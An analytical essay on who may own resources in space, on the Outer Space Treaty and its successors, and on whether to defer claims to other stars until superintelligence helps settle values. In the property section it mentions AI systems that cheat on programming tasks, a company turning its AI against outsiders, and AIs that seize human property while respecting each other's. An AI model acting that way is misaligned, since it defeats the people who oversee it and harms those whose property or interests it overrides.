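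Defenders of private title can reply that a government may recognise a company's possession without asserting sovereignty itself. They can also argue that the 1979 Moon Agreement would not have needed to explicitly bar companies and individuals from owning land if the 1967 ban already covered them. However, drafters often spell out what they think an earlier text implied, and so few states joined the Moon Agreement that it is poor evidence of what the parties to the Outer Space Treaty meant.

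The case against private land titles is stronger, but the main national laws do not rely on such titles. The US law of 2015 disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies and gives citizens no title to land there. It covers only the material they remove.

### Ownership of what a miner removes

Under the 2015 law, American citizens may possess, own, transport, use and sell resources they recover from space. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. These governments can point to Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves space free for all states to use. They read Article II as a rule about territory. A common comparison is with the high seas, where no state owns the water but a fishing crew owns its catch. Sandler traces the American interpretation to at least 1984.

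Opponents answer that Article II forbids appropriation "by means of use", so the freedom to use space cannot include a freedom to take it. Fish stocks can recover, but mined ore is gone for everybody else. Article I also requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, which is hard to reconcile with a first-come rule. Some states and scholars accept mining but want miners to share the proceeds.

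The Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" but leaves open who owns resources brought back to Earth. The Conversation (2015) incorrectly claimed that, until the American law, the treaty had treated these resources as the property of all humankind. The United States brought home 382 kilograms of lunar samples between 1969 and 1972 and has treated them as its own. This is weaker support for commercial mining, though, because other states had little reason to object to samples kept for science.

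The wording alone doesn't settle the dispute. State practice has moved towards allowing ownership, but Sandler considers that practice too narrow and contested to have created a binding rule. National laws give only limited protection. A Luxembourg company can defend its ore in a Luxembourg court, but a government that rejects Luxembourg's interpretation need not respect the company's title.

These laws also don't grant an exclusive right to a deposit before digging begins, which mining companies wanted in Antarctica. A company that owns only what it has already removed could survey a site for years and then find a rival drilling beside it.

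### Safety zones

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched in 2020 as political commitments rather than a treaty, partly fill this gap. Their signatories agree that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. A signatory may also announce a "safety zone" around its operations, and other signatories coordinate with it before entering to avoid harmful interference. The zones should be temporary and no larger than the activity requires.

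Supporters see the zones as a way to carry out duties in the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to show "due regard" for each other and to consult about harmful interference. A lander's exhaust can throw dust and stones a long way, so a base's operators have reason to want warning of landings.

O'Brien's *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* argues that any act of exclusion violates Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, even if its purpose is to create a safety zone. A common-pool resource is one that many people can reach and that each user depletes, such as a shared pasture. *De jure* here means that the law requires space to stay open, even where someone could physically fence it off. On this reading, a miner who kept others away would violate Article II whether or not any government claimed the land.

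How much a safety zone excludes depends on where it is. A hypothetical zone with a radius of two kilometres would cover about 12.6 square kilometres, and the Moon has room for roughly three million of them. But the ridges near its south pole that get sunlight for most of the year are scarce, and a single zone could cover most of one. Padden concludes that the Outer Space Treaty prevents formal claims in space but not claims that are exclusive in practice. China's station at Dome A in Antarctica raises the same problem, except that the other Antarctic Treaty parties could refuse China a managed area there, whereas no body can refuse a safety zone on the Moon.

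The Accords had 59 signatories in December 2025, according to Sandler. That is half the number of states bound by the Outer Space Treaty. China and Russia had not signed.

### A promise to agree later

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the closest space law has come to an explicit deferral. Article 11 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and commits the parties to set up an international regime for exploiting those resources once exploitation is about to become feasible. The regime's aims would include orderly development and equitable sharing of benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. The agreement covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies in the Solar System, so it would not apply to reachable space beyond.

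The Moon Agreement's weakness as a deferral is that it sets no clear rule for the period before states agree on a regime to govern mining. Article 11 bars anyone from owning the Moon's surface, its subsurface or "natural resources in place". On one reading, miners can own minerals once they have removed them, even before a regime exists. On another, commercial mining must wait for the regime, which might otherwise have little left to govern. The Antarctic mining ban avoids this problem because it keeps mining illegal until a binding regime is in force.

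Beldavs notes in *Equitable sharing of benefits of space resources* that the United States introduced common heritage into the draft of the Moon Agreement in 1972, and that the UN General Assembly approved the final text unanimously in 1979. But this approval didn't bind states to the agreement, and no major spacefaring power ratified it. After Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, 17 parties remained.

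The main reason was disagreement over sharing. *The Province and Heritage of Humankind* (Follis, 2018) links the agreement's perceived failure to the divide between developed and developing countries over what fairness required. Buono recounts that both superpowers continued to uphold a right to exploit resources in space. By joining, a state that could mine would have accepted an obligation to share before knowing how much it would have to give up. According to The Space Review's *Beyond UNISPACE*, the L-5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, also campaigned against the agreement because it made no provision for private settlements.

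Some supporters think Article 11 could still serve miners. O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, proposes an agreement that would supply the missing regime. Companies might then get a right that every member state would respect, which national laws can't give them. But the states that can mine would have to join, and they can already license their own companies.

The UN's space committee has taken up the question again. A working group of its legal subcommittee is studying space resources and is due to recommend an initial set of non-binding principles in 2027. The committee has over a hundred members and decides by consensus, so any principles will have to suit both governments that license mining and governments that think such licences unlawful. The committee's 2019 guidelines on the sustainable use of space are a discouraging precedent. States widely endorsed them, but officials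 at several space agencies told Sandler that they decide how far to comply by weighing the costs and benefits.

### Three cases

The dispute over Article II matters much more for large projects than for collecting a bag of soil. Of the two columns on the right, one shows where use would become appropriation if miners own whatever they extract, and the other shows where it would if the treaty forbids exclusion, as O'Brien argues.

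| Case | Miners own what they extract | Exclusion is appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Selling lunar soil | Only if the seller claims the site | When the seller keeps others away from the site |
| Consuming an asteroid | Perhaps never | At the latest, when others can no longer use it |
| Surrounding the Sun with collectors | Never, if nobody claims the Sun or its orbits | When latecomers cannot get a place or enough light |

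**Selling lunar soil.** In 2020 NASA gave contracts to several companies, including the Japanese company ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary, to collect small amounts of lunar soil and sell it to the agency. Sandler sees the choice of foreign companies as a signal that extraction and sale across borders were already acceptable. The contracts are useful evidence of what governments believe, but ispace's first two landers crashed, in April 2023 and June 2025, before the company could complete a sale. Because such a small amount leaves plenty for others, the sale is hard to fault even on O'Brien's reading, unless the company keeps others away from the site. Those who think "use" cannot include taking would object to a sale of any size.

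A company could come to own a whole asteroid without ever claiming it, if each tonne becomes its property on extraction. An asteroid 100 metres across, with a density of two tonnes per cubic metre, contains about a million tonnes of material. A company that removed 1,000 tonnes a day would finish in just under three years. In such a case, a rule cannot both allow all extraction and completely forbid appropriation of the asteroid.

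One solution is to deny that a rock this small is a "celestial body", a term the treaty leaves undefined, but the same problem would arise with a larger asteroid. Another is to rely on Article I, which provides for "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". Access is impossible once the asteroid is gone, so the miner would have to leave some of it or get other states' agreement first. But the treaty doesn't specify how much must remain, and a 50% limit on mining would be as arbitrary as a 90% limit. A freeze wouldn't help either, because withholding title doesn't restore what a miner has consumed.

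**Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors.** Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A large enough swarm of orbiting collectors could catch most of the rest. No single collector occupies territory, and its owner need not claim the Sun. Someone who reads Article II as a rule about land would therefore see no appropriation, even if one company captured all the light. Building the swarm might consume asteroids or part of a planet, which would raise the previous problem on a larger scale.

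If exclusion is the test, the result depends on whether one measures the share of energy taken or the amount left. If the first builder captures 99% of the Sun's output, the remaining 1% is still about 22 million times what Earth receives. The builder could argue that nobody lacks energy, while a rival could argue that a hundredfold advantage would let the builder dominate everyone else. Article II provides no way to choose between these measures. The duty to show due regard for others might require gaps in the swarm, and would certainly matter if the swarm shaded Earth, but it does not set the share a builder may take.

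The same arguments would apply to a probe that surrounded another star. Its operator could obey the ban on claims and still leave nothing for anyone who arrived later.

### Has the treaty stopped doing its job?

In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that the institutions states built to govern space during the Cold War "no longer effectively serve their intended functions". They criticise the treaty for relying on goodwill, with no real means of enforcement and no definite way to settle disputes. They also fear that the first countries to reach the Moon will take the best sites and leave others to work around them.

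They describe themselves as astronomers, not scholars of war or international relations, and most of their examples concern weapons, debris and crowded orbits. These problems are serious but have little bearing on territorial claims. No state has claimed a celestial body since the treaty took effect in October 1967, but for most of that time nobody could have made much use of a claim. The absence of claims is therefore weaker evidence of success than it sounds, as is the lack of mines in Antarctica. Critics noticed this at once. The *Chicago Tribune*, which Buono quotes, wrote that there was nothing to gain from a military installation on the Moon.

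The treaty had already faced a harder test over a Soviet weapon. Two days before the signing in January 1967, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead partway around the Earth in orbit before bringing it down. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Some American officials thought the missile clearly violated the ban, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested that it complied because it did not complete an orbit. Both governments wanted to keep the treaty, and did so by accepting a narrow reading of the ban. Governments that want access to minerals could similarly narrow the meaning of "appropriation".

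Buono describes how Brazil successfully pressed to move the promise of benefit for all countries from the preamble into Article I, an operative part of the treaty. Barentine and Venkatesan therefore go too far when they write that the treaty's makers "wholly shut out" developing countries. But those countries failed to get a definition of "benefit", and richer states have been able to interpret it loosely ever since.

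The treaty's ban on territorial claims has held, but the treaty has never contained a rule for how much anyone may use. This omission matters more now that companies are trying to mine. The claim that the treaty *no longer* works is therefore only partly right. Barentine and Venkatesan themselves call it "our best option to date", and replacing it could remove the ban on claims while states argued about resources.

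The Antarctic parties were able to add rules on marine life and mining to a short treaty partly because they met regularly. The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties and no meeting of its own. Sandler proposes a regular conference where the parties could agree on what the treaty's terms mean. Under the law of treaties, such an agreement can guide how everyone interprets the text without amending it, so governments would not need to ratify it. The conference could define "appropriation", for instance, or set limits on safety zones. Any agreement would still need the consent of governments that license space mining and of those that consider it illegal.

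## The argument for deferring claims to space, premise by premise

Under the Outer Space Treaty, no state can claim another star, but a probe's operator could still use up everything around one. Forethought suggests an agreement that would prevent this by banning settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. People could then use superintelligence to help them decide how to govern settlement before it began. 80,000 Hours also favours reflecting first, and it lists the Antarctic Treaty among the cases worth studying for ways to avoid conflict in space, but its reasons for waiting do not depend on that comparison.

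The full argument for deferral has five premises:

1. The first division of reachable space could be vast and hard to reverse.
2. Nobody yet knows well enough what that space is for.
3. An open race would reward speed, whatever the winner planned to do with the space.
4. Waiting costs little.
5. Agreement is easier before anyone knows who would win.

The conclusion is that states, companies and AI developers should agree soon to leave reachable space unclaimed until humanity has a better-considered view of how to use it.

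The argument depends on a bad division being hard to undo, since people would otherwise have little reason to wait. Waiting must also not do too much harm, or a poor division now might be better than a good one later. Finally, somebody must be able to enforce the agreement.

### How lasting the first division would be

Forethought compares settlement in space with the growth of Russia, where a temporary lead in technology became a lasting lead in territory. Russia was a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s. By 1900 it had increased its territory fifty-fold, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Its government has collapsed more than once since then, but the modern state is still powerful, largely because of the land it inherited.

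The same could happen on a larger scale in the Solar System. A company that captured a thousandth of the Sun's light would have about two million times as much as Earth receives. It could come to dominate every country without attacking them or making them poorer.

A lead in the Solar System could then determine who gets the rest of reachable space. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time with the same technology, and can both turn resources into speed. If each knows what the other is doing, the group with more resources can send a faster probe to every destination and arrive first. A group with 60% of the Solar System's resources might therefore end up with nearly all of reachable space.

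A head start is not always decisive. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80% of the Solar System's resources to send a probe to a destination 200 light-years away, which it reaches in 240 years. A rival with slower craft would need 361 years for the same trip. But if the rival first gathers material from nearby stars, it can launch a much faster probe and arrive after 214 years. To overtake the first group, it must gather for between 7 and 40 years.

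Sandberg assumes that once someone has settled a star system, nobody can gain by taking it from them. Settlers who can convert matter into energy could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up resources on the attack and get nothing back. This would deter an invader who wanted the resources but not one who wanted the settlers dead. 80,000 Hours is less sure that defenders would have the advantage and suggests that the openness of space might favour attackers. If it did, the first division of space might not last, but people would be correcting it by war. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that distance would also make it hard to punish a conqueror, since news of an attack on one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next.

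### Whether anyone would still respect property

Some writers on AI expect investors to own galaxies one day. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises the idea that people will soon be able to trade OpenAI shares for them. Property depends on somebody's power to protect it, and superintelligence would be more powerful than any court or army. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. An AI that did not share human goals would have no reason to honour entries in a government database. One that did care about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

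A reply to the essay, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a middle case in which superintelligence might uphold the existing legal system because nobody had time to replace it. This could happen if developers succeed in training their systems to follow a written specification, as they currently try to do, since the specification includes obeying the law. Alexander doubts that a chief executive could secretly rewrite the specification to take power, because the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government would object. Other commenters answered that present systems cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed the rules. They also pointed out that a whole company could turn its AI against outsiders even if its chief executive couldn't turn it against the company.

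*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a kinder way for property to disappear, in which well-aligned AI might level out inequality at once or first let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. The essay is not optimistic, because companies would have to tell their AI systems to follow the systems' own moral judgment.

Another defence of property relies on the AIs' own interests. *The case for AI property rights*, by Assadi, argues that AIs that owned property would avoid seizing human property, even when they easily could, because each would fear being next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). His argument works best if AIs can't separate human property from their own. If they can, they may protect each other's holdings and take ours. European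 empires often recognised one another's titles while seizing land from people whose ownership they did not recognise.

I find no version of this dispute that would make the first division easier to reverse.

If an AI takes everything, or a small group takes it with an AI's help, the losers will have even less chance of getting it back than they would in court. The objection does limit how useful an agreement could be. An AI that ignored property deeds would probably ignore a treaty too, so deferral could only help if superintelligence obeys the law or the people who made the agreement. The objection also counts against copying the Antarctic freeze exactly. Withholding legal title wouldn't deter anyone who could hold a galaxy without it, so an agreement would also have to restrict the launch of probes.

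### Whether anyone knows what space is for

The best use of a galaxy depends on questions that philosophers have not settled. The energy of one star could support an enormous number of good lives if computers can be conscious and live well, but a galaxy full of computers might contain nothing of value if they can't. Forethought notes that people don't know or agree on what makes something conscious. They also disagree about whether creating extra happy people makes the world better, or whether what matters is how well existing people live. Someone who thinks extra happy people make the world better has a strong reason to settle as many galaxies as possible, while someone who thinks what matters is how well existing people live may have almost none.

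Past mistakes are another reason for doubt. Many educated people in 1700 defended slavery. If they had had self-copying probes, they might have spread slavery to places no later reformer could reach. People today may be making errors that are as serious and as hard for them to see.

AI could shorten the wait, perhaps to a few years. Suppose negotiators want to ban torture throughout space. They would first have to define it for minds very unlike human ones, which means working out what makes an experience bad. An AI that could do this well could probably answer most other questions in ethics with a little more time, so the negotiators might as well ask it what a good future would look like before they divide anything. Philosophy may also be among the fields that AI speeds up most, because it needs no slow or expensive experiments.

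But AI may prove much better at engineering than at philosophy. A developer can test a program by running it and a mathematician can check a proof, but nobody has a similar test for an answer about the value of creating new people. If developers reward answers that human judges like, the resulting system may be persuasive but wrong. Forethought suggests that AI could earn trust through accurate forecasts and correct answers in mathematics, and that this trust could carry over to questions that are harder to check. It might, but forecasting elections well is weak evidence of good judgment about ethics.

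Agreement between systems that different developers had trained separately would be better evidence, if people could follow the reasons for it and failed to refute them. It still would not be conclusive, because the systems might have learned the same mistake from the same human writing.

People would also have to accept the answer. Forethought warns that leaders may follow only advice they already like, much as they now choose advisers partly for loyalty. So even if an AI settled a philosophical question, the parties to a negotiation that depends on it might still fail to agree.

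Values may also never converge, however long people reflect, in which case a deferral that lasts until everyone agrees would last forever. But people can divide space sensibly without sharing values, as long as they know what they want. Suppose one group wants as many galaxies as possible and doesn't mind where they are, while another cares only about the Milky Way and its neighbours. If each gets half of every region, both are half satisfied. If the second group takes the nearby galaxies and the first takes the rest, both get almost everything they want. Waiting can help them discover such a trade.

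### What a race would reward

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers would behave if nobody could enforce property rights in empty star systems and each system went to whoever reached it first. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, not to advise on policy.

In his model, each colony grows for a while and then launches $N$ craft toward other stars. Many are lost on the way, so that $A$ craft have to set out for one to arrive. A colony therefore produces $N/A$ new colonies on average. If $x$ is the distance from one colony to the next and $T$ is the time between their foundings, the settlers at the very front are those who achieve

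$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{N}{A} \geq 1$$

The settlers at the front travel as fast as they can while still replacing themselves. Suppose each colony there produces ten new ones. Some settlers could pull ahead by launching earlier or building faster craft, though each of their colonies would then produce only five. Others could overtake them by accepting two. This continues until each colony at the front produces just one successor and puts all its surplus into speed. Anyone who stopped to build a good society would have fallen behind long before. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which consumes whatever burns easily and moves on.

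Settlers in Hanson's model only need to differ in what they want at the start, even if none of them values speed for its own sake. The race then determines whose descendants are in front. This process takes many generations, however, and Hanson acknowledges that other assumptions would be reasonable. He left coordination between colonies for later work. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but there is little coordination on any larger scale.

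Sandberg doubts that a race would waste so much. Probes could travel directly from one galaxy to another, so settlement might take only a few generations, leaving little time for selection. The material needed to reach very high speeds is also small compared with what settlers could gain. For example, settlers could collect eight times as much energy for launches by harvesting a region only twice as wide.

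He still concludes that people should set rules before settlers lose contact with each other, because early conflicts could otherwise cause enormous waste. Sandberg and colleagues had earlier argued that most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of $10^{30}$.

A race with only one generation of probes would not reward good plans either. In Sandberg's calculations, a group that turns a fraction $f$ of its material into probes and the rest into energy can reach a speed of

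$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

If a group puts half of its material into probes, they can travel at 87% of light speed. If it puts in only a tenth, they can reach 99.5%, but it gets a fifth as many probes of the same mass. A weaker group might therefore send a few very fast probes to the best targets and hope that its rival doesn't notice in time. Once both sides approach the highest speed their craft can survive, they may risk launching probes that will probably fail. The winner is likely to be whoever has the most resources, is the most secretive or takes the biggest risks.

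Competition often rewards merit, and Forethought credits it with much of human progress, since firms that compete for customers have to offer better or cheaper products. Competition for empty star systems lacks that incentive because there are no customers. Forethought also expects some contests during rapid growth to favour whoever is most willing to ignore safety or ethics. The premise therefore holds despite Sandberg's criticism, although the danger is more that the wrong people would control space than that they would use up its resources.

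### The price of waiting

Reachable space shrinks every year as the universe expands. Sandberg puts the distance to its edge, $R_{\max}$, at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15.4 billion light-years. A probe that leaves a year later can reach about one light-year less far. Since volume depends on the cube of distance, the share lost each year is about

$$\frac{3 \times 1}{15.4 \times 10^9} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

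This is two parts in 10 billion. Slower probes reach a smaller region but lose the same share of it. If there are 10 billion reachable galaxies, as Forethought estimates, the losses are as follows.

| Delay | Share of reachable space lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 200 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 2,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 2 million |

Stars also burn fuel while people wait. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so it uses about two parts in ten billion of its remaining life each year. Counting this would perhaps double the loss for stars like the Sun, but the loss would still be tiny.

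In absolute terms the loss is huge, because two galaxies a year contain about 200 billion stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it would be tragic if humanity never settled space, since so many worthwhile lives would never exist, according to Nautilus. But in *Astronomical Waste*, which 80,000 Hours quotes, he argues that "the consideration of risk trumps the consideration of opportunity cost", because galaxies last for billions of years while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. On the figures above, cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

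The same reasoning can count against waiting. If a deferral had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanent, that risk alone would be as bad as 5,000 years of delay. A 1% chance would be as bad as 50 million years. A deferral could become permanent if the authority enforcing it refused to give up its power, or if people grew so used to waiting that they no longer wanted to leave Earth. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, warns that sceptical arguments about settlement could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

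Waiting might also leave humanity more exposed to disaster. If everyone stays in one planetary system, and each year brings a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone there, the annual risk is about 500,000 times the share of reachable galaxies lost each year to the expansion of the universe. Distant settlements might survive such a catastrophe. But the Nautilus article argues, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations, that settling space could make human extinction more likely. The harm from waiting therefore depends much more on whether settlement would make people safer than on how many galaxies move out of reach.

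A short delay may not postpone arrival at very distant targets, because a probe launched later can arrive first while engineers are still making probes faster. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, an increase in speed of about one part in a billion makes up for leaving a year later.

The claim that people alive now would lose little by waiting is much stronger for other stars than for the Moon, the asteroids and sunlight. A probe sent to another galaxy would bring them nothing back, so they would lose little if it left a century later. The exceptions are people who hope to travel to a nearby star themselves, for whom a 100-year delay would be effectively permanent. People would lose far more from a ban on industry within the Solar System, though they could still keep growing richer for some time. Forethought estimates that solar power from less than 2% of the world's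 oceans or deserts could raise energy use a hundredfold. But space-based solar farms could capture over a billion times more than that.

### Agreeing before the winner is known

Forethought argues that rivals should make agreements before they know who will develop superintelligence first, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

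A state may prefer a guaranteed share of space to a chance at all of it, because extra resources usually matter less to someone who already has plenty. Suppose a state values its share at the square root of the share's size, with all of space worth 1. A guaranteed fifth is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. If two rivals consider an equal split, each half is worth about 0.71, so each rival should accept if it thinks its chance of winning everything is 71% or less.

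The parties don't need to agree on their chances of winning, but overconfidence can prevent a deal. If two parties each put their own chance at 75%, both will refuse, although at least one of them must be wrong. The argument is also weaker for anyone who values each extra galaxy as much as the last, such as someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible. That person has no reason to prefer a guaranteed fifth of the galaxies to a one-in-five chance of getting them all, unless the race would be dangerous or wasteful.

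Deferring claims is easier to accept than dividing space in one respect, because rivals don't have to agree on shares. But a country that expects to win soon would still give up its lead. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on claims to the Moon partly because neither was sure of getting there first.

Governments may not negotiate over something that seems so remote. According to Forethought, few decision-makers have taken in the possibility of rapid AI-driven progress, and officials dealing with a war or an election have little time to think about other galaxies. 80,000 Hours suggests that remoteness could help, because countries that care little about gains in the distant future may give them up to show they are willing to cooperate. It adds that this may not happen in practice and that such agreements might not last long enough to matter.

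The history of space law gives some support to both views. The United States accepted the Outer Space Treaty's unlimited scope when doing so required no sacrifice, but the major spacefaring powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement even though lunar mining was still a distant prospect. Governments seem willing to make promises about the distant future when they sacrifice nothing by doing so, which is also a reason to doubt that they will keep those promises once space becomes valuable.

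The best period for negotiating may therefore be short, because leaders have to take the prospect seriously enough to send negotiators but not yet know which country or company will win. Forethought proposes agreeing in advance on a sign that rapid AI progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. States could now sign a deferral that would take effect at such a point, although a country in the lead would have an incentive to deny having reached it.

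### Short and indefinite delays

The five premises do not all support the same length of delay.

| Reason to defer | Length of delay it supports |
|---|---|
| The first division is hard to reverse | Until a serious mistake is unlikely |
| Nobody knows what space is for | Years if AI can answer the main questions, indefinite if everyone has to agree |
| A race rewards speed | Until there is an accepted way to divide space |
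| Waiting costs little | Up to millions of years, if the risk of catastrophe or permanent delay stays very low |
| Agreement is easier early | No particular length, only an early start |

The delay would become indefinite only if claims had to wait for universal agreement about values, or for near certainty that no mistake remains. Anyone who insists on either condition can no longer argue that waiting loses little, because a delay that never ends loses all of reachable space. The argument is strongest for a delay that gives people time to consult capable AI and negotiate a division, without requiring everyone to want the same future.

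## Whether a freeze could hold in space

Five conditions have helped the Antarctic freeze last. They differ between the Solar System, where people could still inspect and undo one another's work, and other stars, where people mostly could not.

| Condition | Antarctica | Solar System | Other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value relative to cost | Has held so far | Holds now, but fails once machines can build more machines in space | Fails for anyone who wants distant galaxies |
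| Visible breaches | A claim has to be public | Big projects are visible, but their purpose may not be | Rivals might see the launch, but not what follows |
| Reversible breaches | Mostly | Partly, while others are strong enough to insist | No |
| Few, roughly matched rivals | Twelve signatories, two of them superpowers | Few today, but a small lead can grow fast | A single sender is enough |
| A permitted activity | Science | Plenty, but the same industry could power a launch | Science, if inspectors can recognise it |

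### What a launch would take

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what humanity would need to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They were interested in aliens, because the easier the task is, the stranger it is that none have arrived here from another galaxy. The most energy-intensive of their main designs would need about six hours of power from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

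"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the replicator, the part of a self-copying probe that makes the copies, weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Nearly all the rest of the probe's mass is a rocket for slowing down, since a launcher that stays behind, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, gives the probe its initial speed. If the probe travels at 80% of light speed and slows down with a fusion rocket, it must weigh 15 tonnes at launch to land the 30-gram replicator.

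| Way of slowing down | Mass of each probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None, only cosmic expansion | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

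The material for the solar collectors would come from Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on its surface would power the first mines. Machines would turn half the mined material into collectors, put them into orbit around the Sun and beam their power back to run more mines. If processing each batch takes five years, the whole planet would be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

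The times in the table leave out those decades of building, and they depend heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design. At that weight the fusion programme would need the swarm's full output for 11,400 years. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe like a grenade, so their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed. Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way, and they concede that launching straight from the Sun may not work. Probes might first need staging points outside the galaxy.

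Forethought estimates that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes would take less than a minute of sunlight. This figure is lower because it covers only the minimum energy to send one probe to each galaxy, with no losses or spares. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that sending probes to every star in the Milky Way and all the galaxies outside it would take minutes or hours of sunlight. The journeys would take far longer than the launches, from about a decade to 30 billion years at 99% of light speed.

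### How small a doubt would be enough

In the two-state model of a freeze, a state gains by breaking the freeze when $p > 2c/V$. Here $p$ is the chance that the freeze collapses and presence established during it then counts toward a claim, $c$ is the cost of establishing a presence, and $V$ is the value of the territory.

Energy gives a rough way to put cosmic stakes into the formula. Let $c$ be all the sunlight of the 31 years it takes to build the swarm. This is much too high, because there are few collectors for most of that time. Let $V$ be the future output of a single star like the Sun, with five billion years left, which is much too low. Then a launch pays when

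$$p > \frac{2 \times 31}{5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-8}$$

A state would therefore launch if it saw even a one-in-80-million chance that the freeze would fail. No state could be that confident in a treaty. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted 65 years, but a treaty with a 1% risk of collapse each year would have about an even chance of lasting that long.

The calculation assumes that a state values energy in proportion to its amount, but few governments do. More generally, a launch is worthwhile to a state when $pG > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the freeze fails, $G$ is what the state thinks it would gain, and $c$ is the cost of launching. A state that is 99% sure the freeze will hold will not launch if it values the gain at less than 100 times the cost. A government that cares mainly about its citizens over the next century might put $G$ at almost nothing, because nothing from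 another galaxy would reach them.

Governments with little use for extra resources may also prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) makes this argument about the benefits of superintelligence.

But if each extra unit of resources matters less to a state than the one before, the state loses more by being left with nothing than it gains by winning everything. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a launch costs 3, and two rivals each think the freeze has a 7% chance of failing. The table compares a state that values every galaxy equally with one that values its share at the square root of the share's size. Each figure is the expected gain from launching, before subtracting the cost of 3.

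| How the state values its share | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| By the square root of its size | 2.1 | 4.9 |

A state that values every galaxy equally will launch whatever its rival does, but a state that values galaxies by the square root of their number will launch only if it expects its rival to. Two states of the second kind could leave space alone for centuries, though a false alarm could lead both to launch.

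The square root alone cannot make a freeze hold when the stakes are as large as in the energy calculation, because it would only raise the threshold for launching first from one in 80 million to one in 47 million. The reply therefore works for governments that would soon have as much as they wanted, but not for anyone who wants as many galaxies as possible.

### Whether rivals would see it coming

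A star's energy, unlike a territorial claim in Antarctica, is useful to its holder even if nobody else knows about it, so rivals would have to watch for preparations to collect it.

Countries could monitor each other fairly well within the Solar System. Forethought expects that if the United States or China suddenly accelerated its AI development, the other would find out, and it notes that industrial growth is even easier to see. Each country could pledge to build only a limited amount of new power generation each year and watch whether the other did the same. They would face the same choice every year, so a country that cheated would lose the other's cooperation the following year.

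A freeze works less well when industry grows by copying itself. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for dismantling Mercury, most of the planet is still there after 27 years. If capacity doubled every year, a rival that started three years late would have an eighth of the leader's capacity until the leader began to run out of material. Governments would have to object while the project still looked small and its owner could describe it as only a mine with some solar panels.

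The launcher would be hard to hide. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated a probe at a thousand times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 6 billion kilometres long to bring it to 80% of light speed, which is longer than the distance from the Sun to Neptune. A shorter barrel would need proportionally greater acceleration. Lasers don't need a barrel, but they would need at least as much energy.

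Whether somebody could launch without first building a swarm depends on the weight of the replicator. Sending one 5-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed would take about 1% of the energy the world uses in a year. If 30-gram replicators are possible, and someone can make the antimatter fuel, a large country might manage this with power stations on Earth. With a 500-tonne replicator and a fusion rocket, a single launch at 80% of light speed would take as much energy as the world now uses in tens of millions of years. That would require a swarm, which other countries would have had decades to notice. A slower heavy probe would need much less energy, but faster craft might overtake it.

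### Why nobody could call a probe back

A radio order to turn around travels at the speed of light, but the probe has a head start. If the probe travels at a fraction $v$ of light speed and the order follows $t$ years after launch, the order catches up after a further

$$\frac{vt}{1-v} \text{ years}$$

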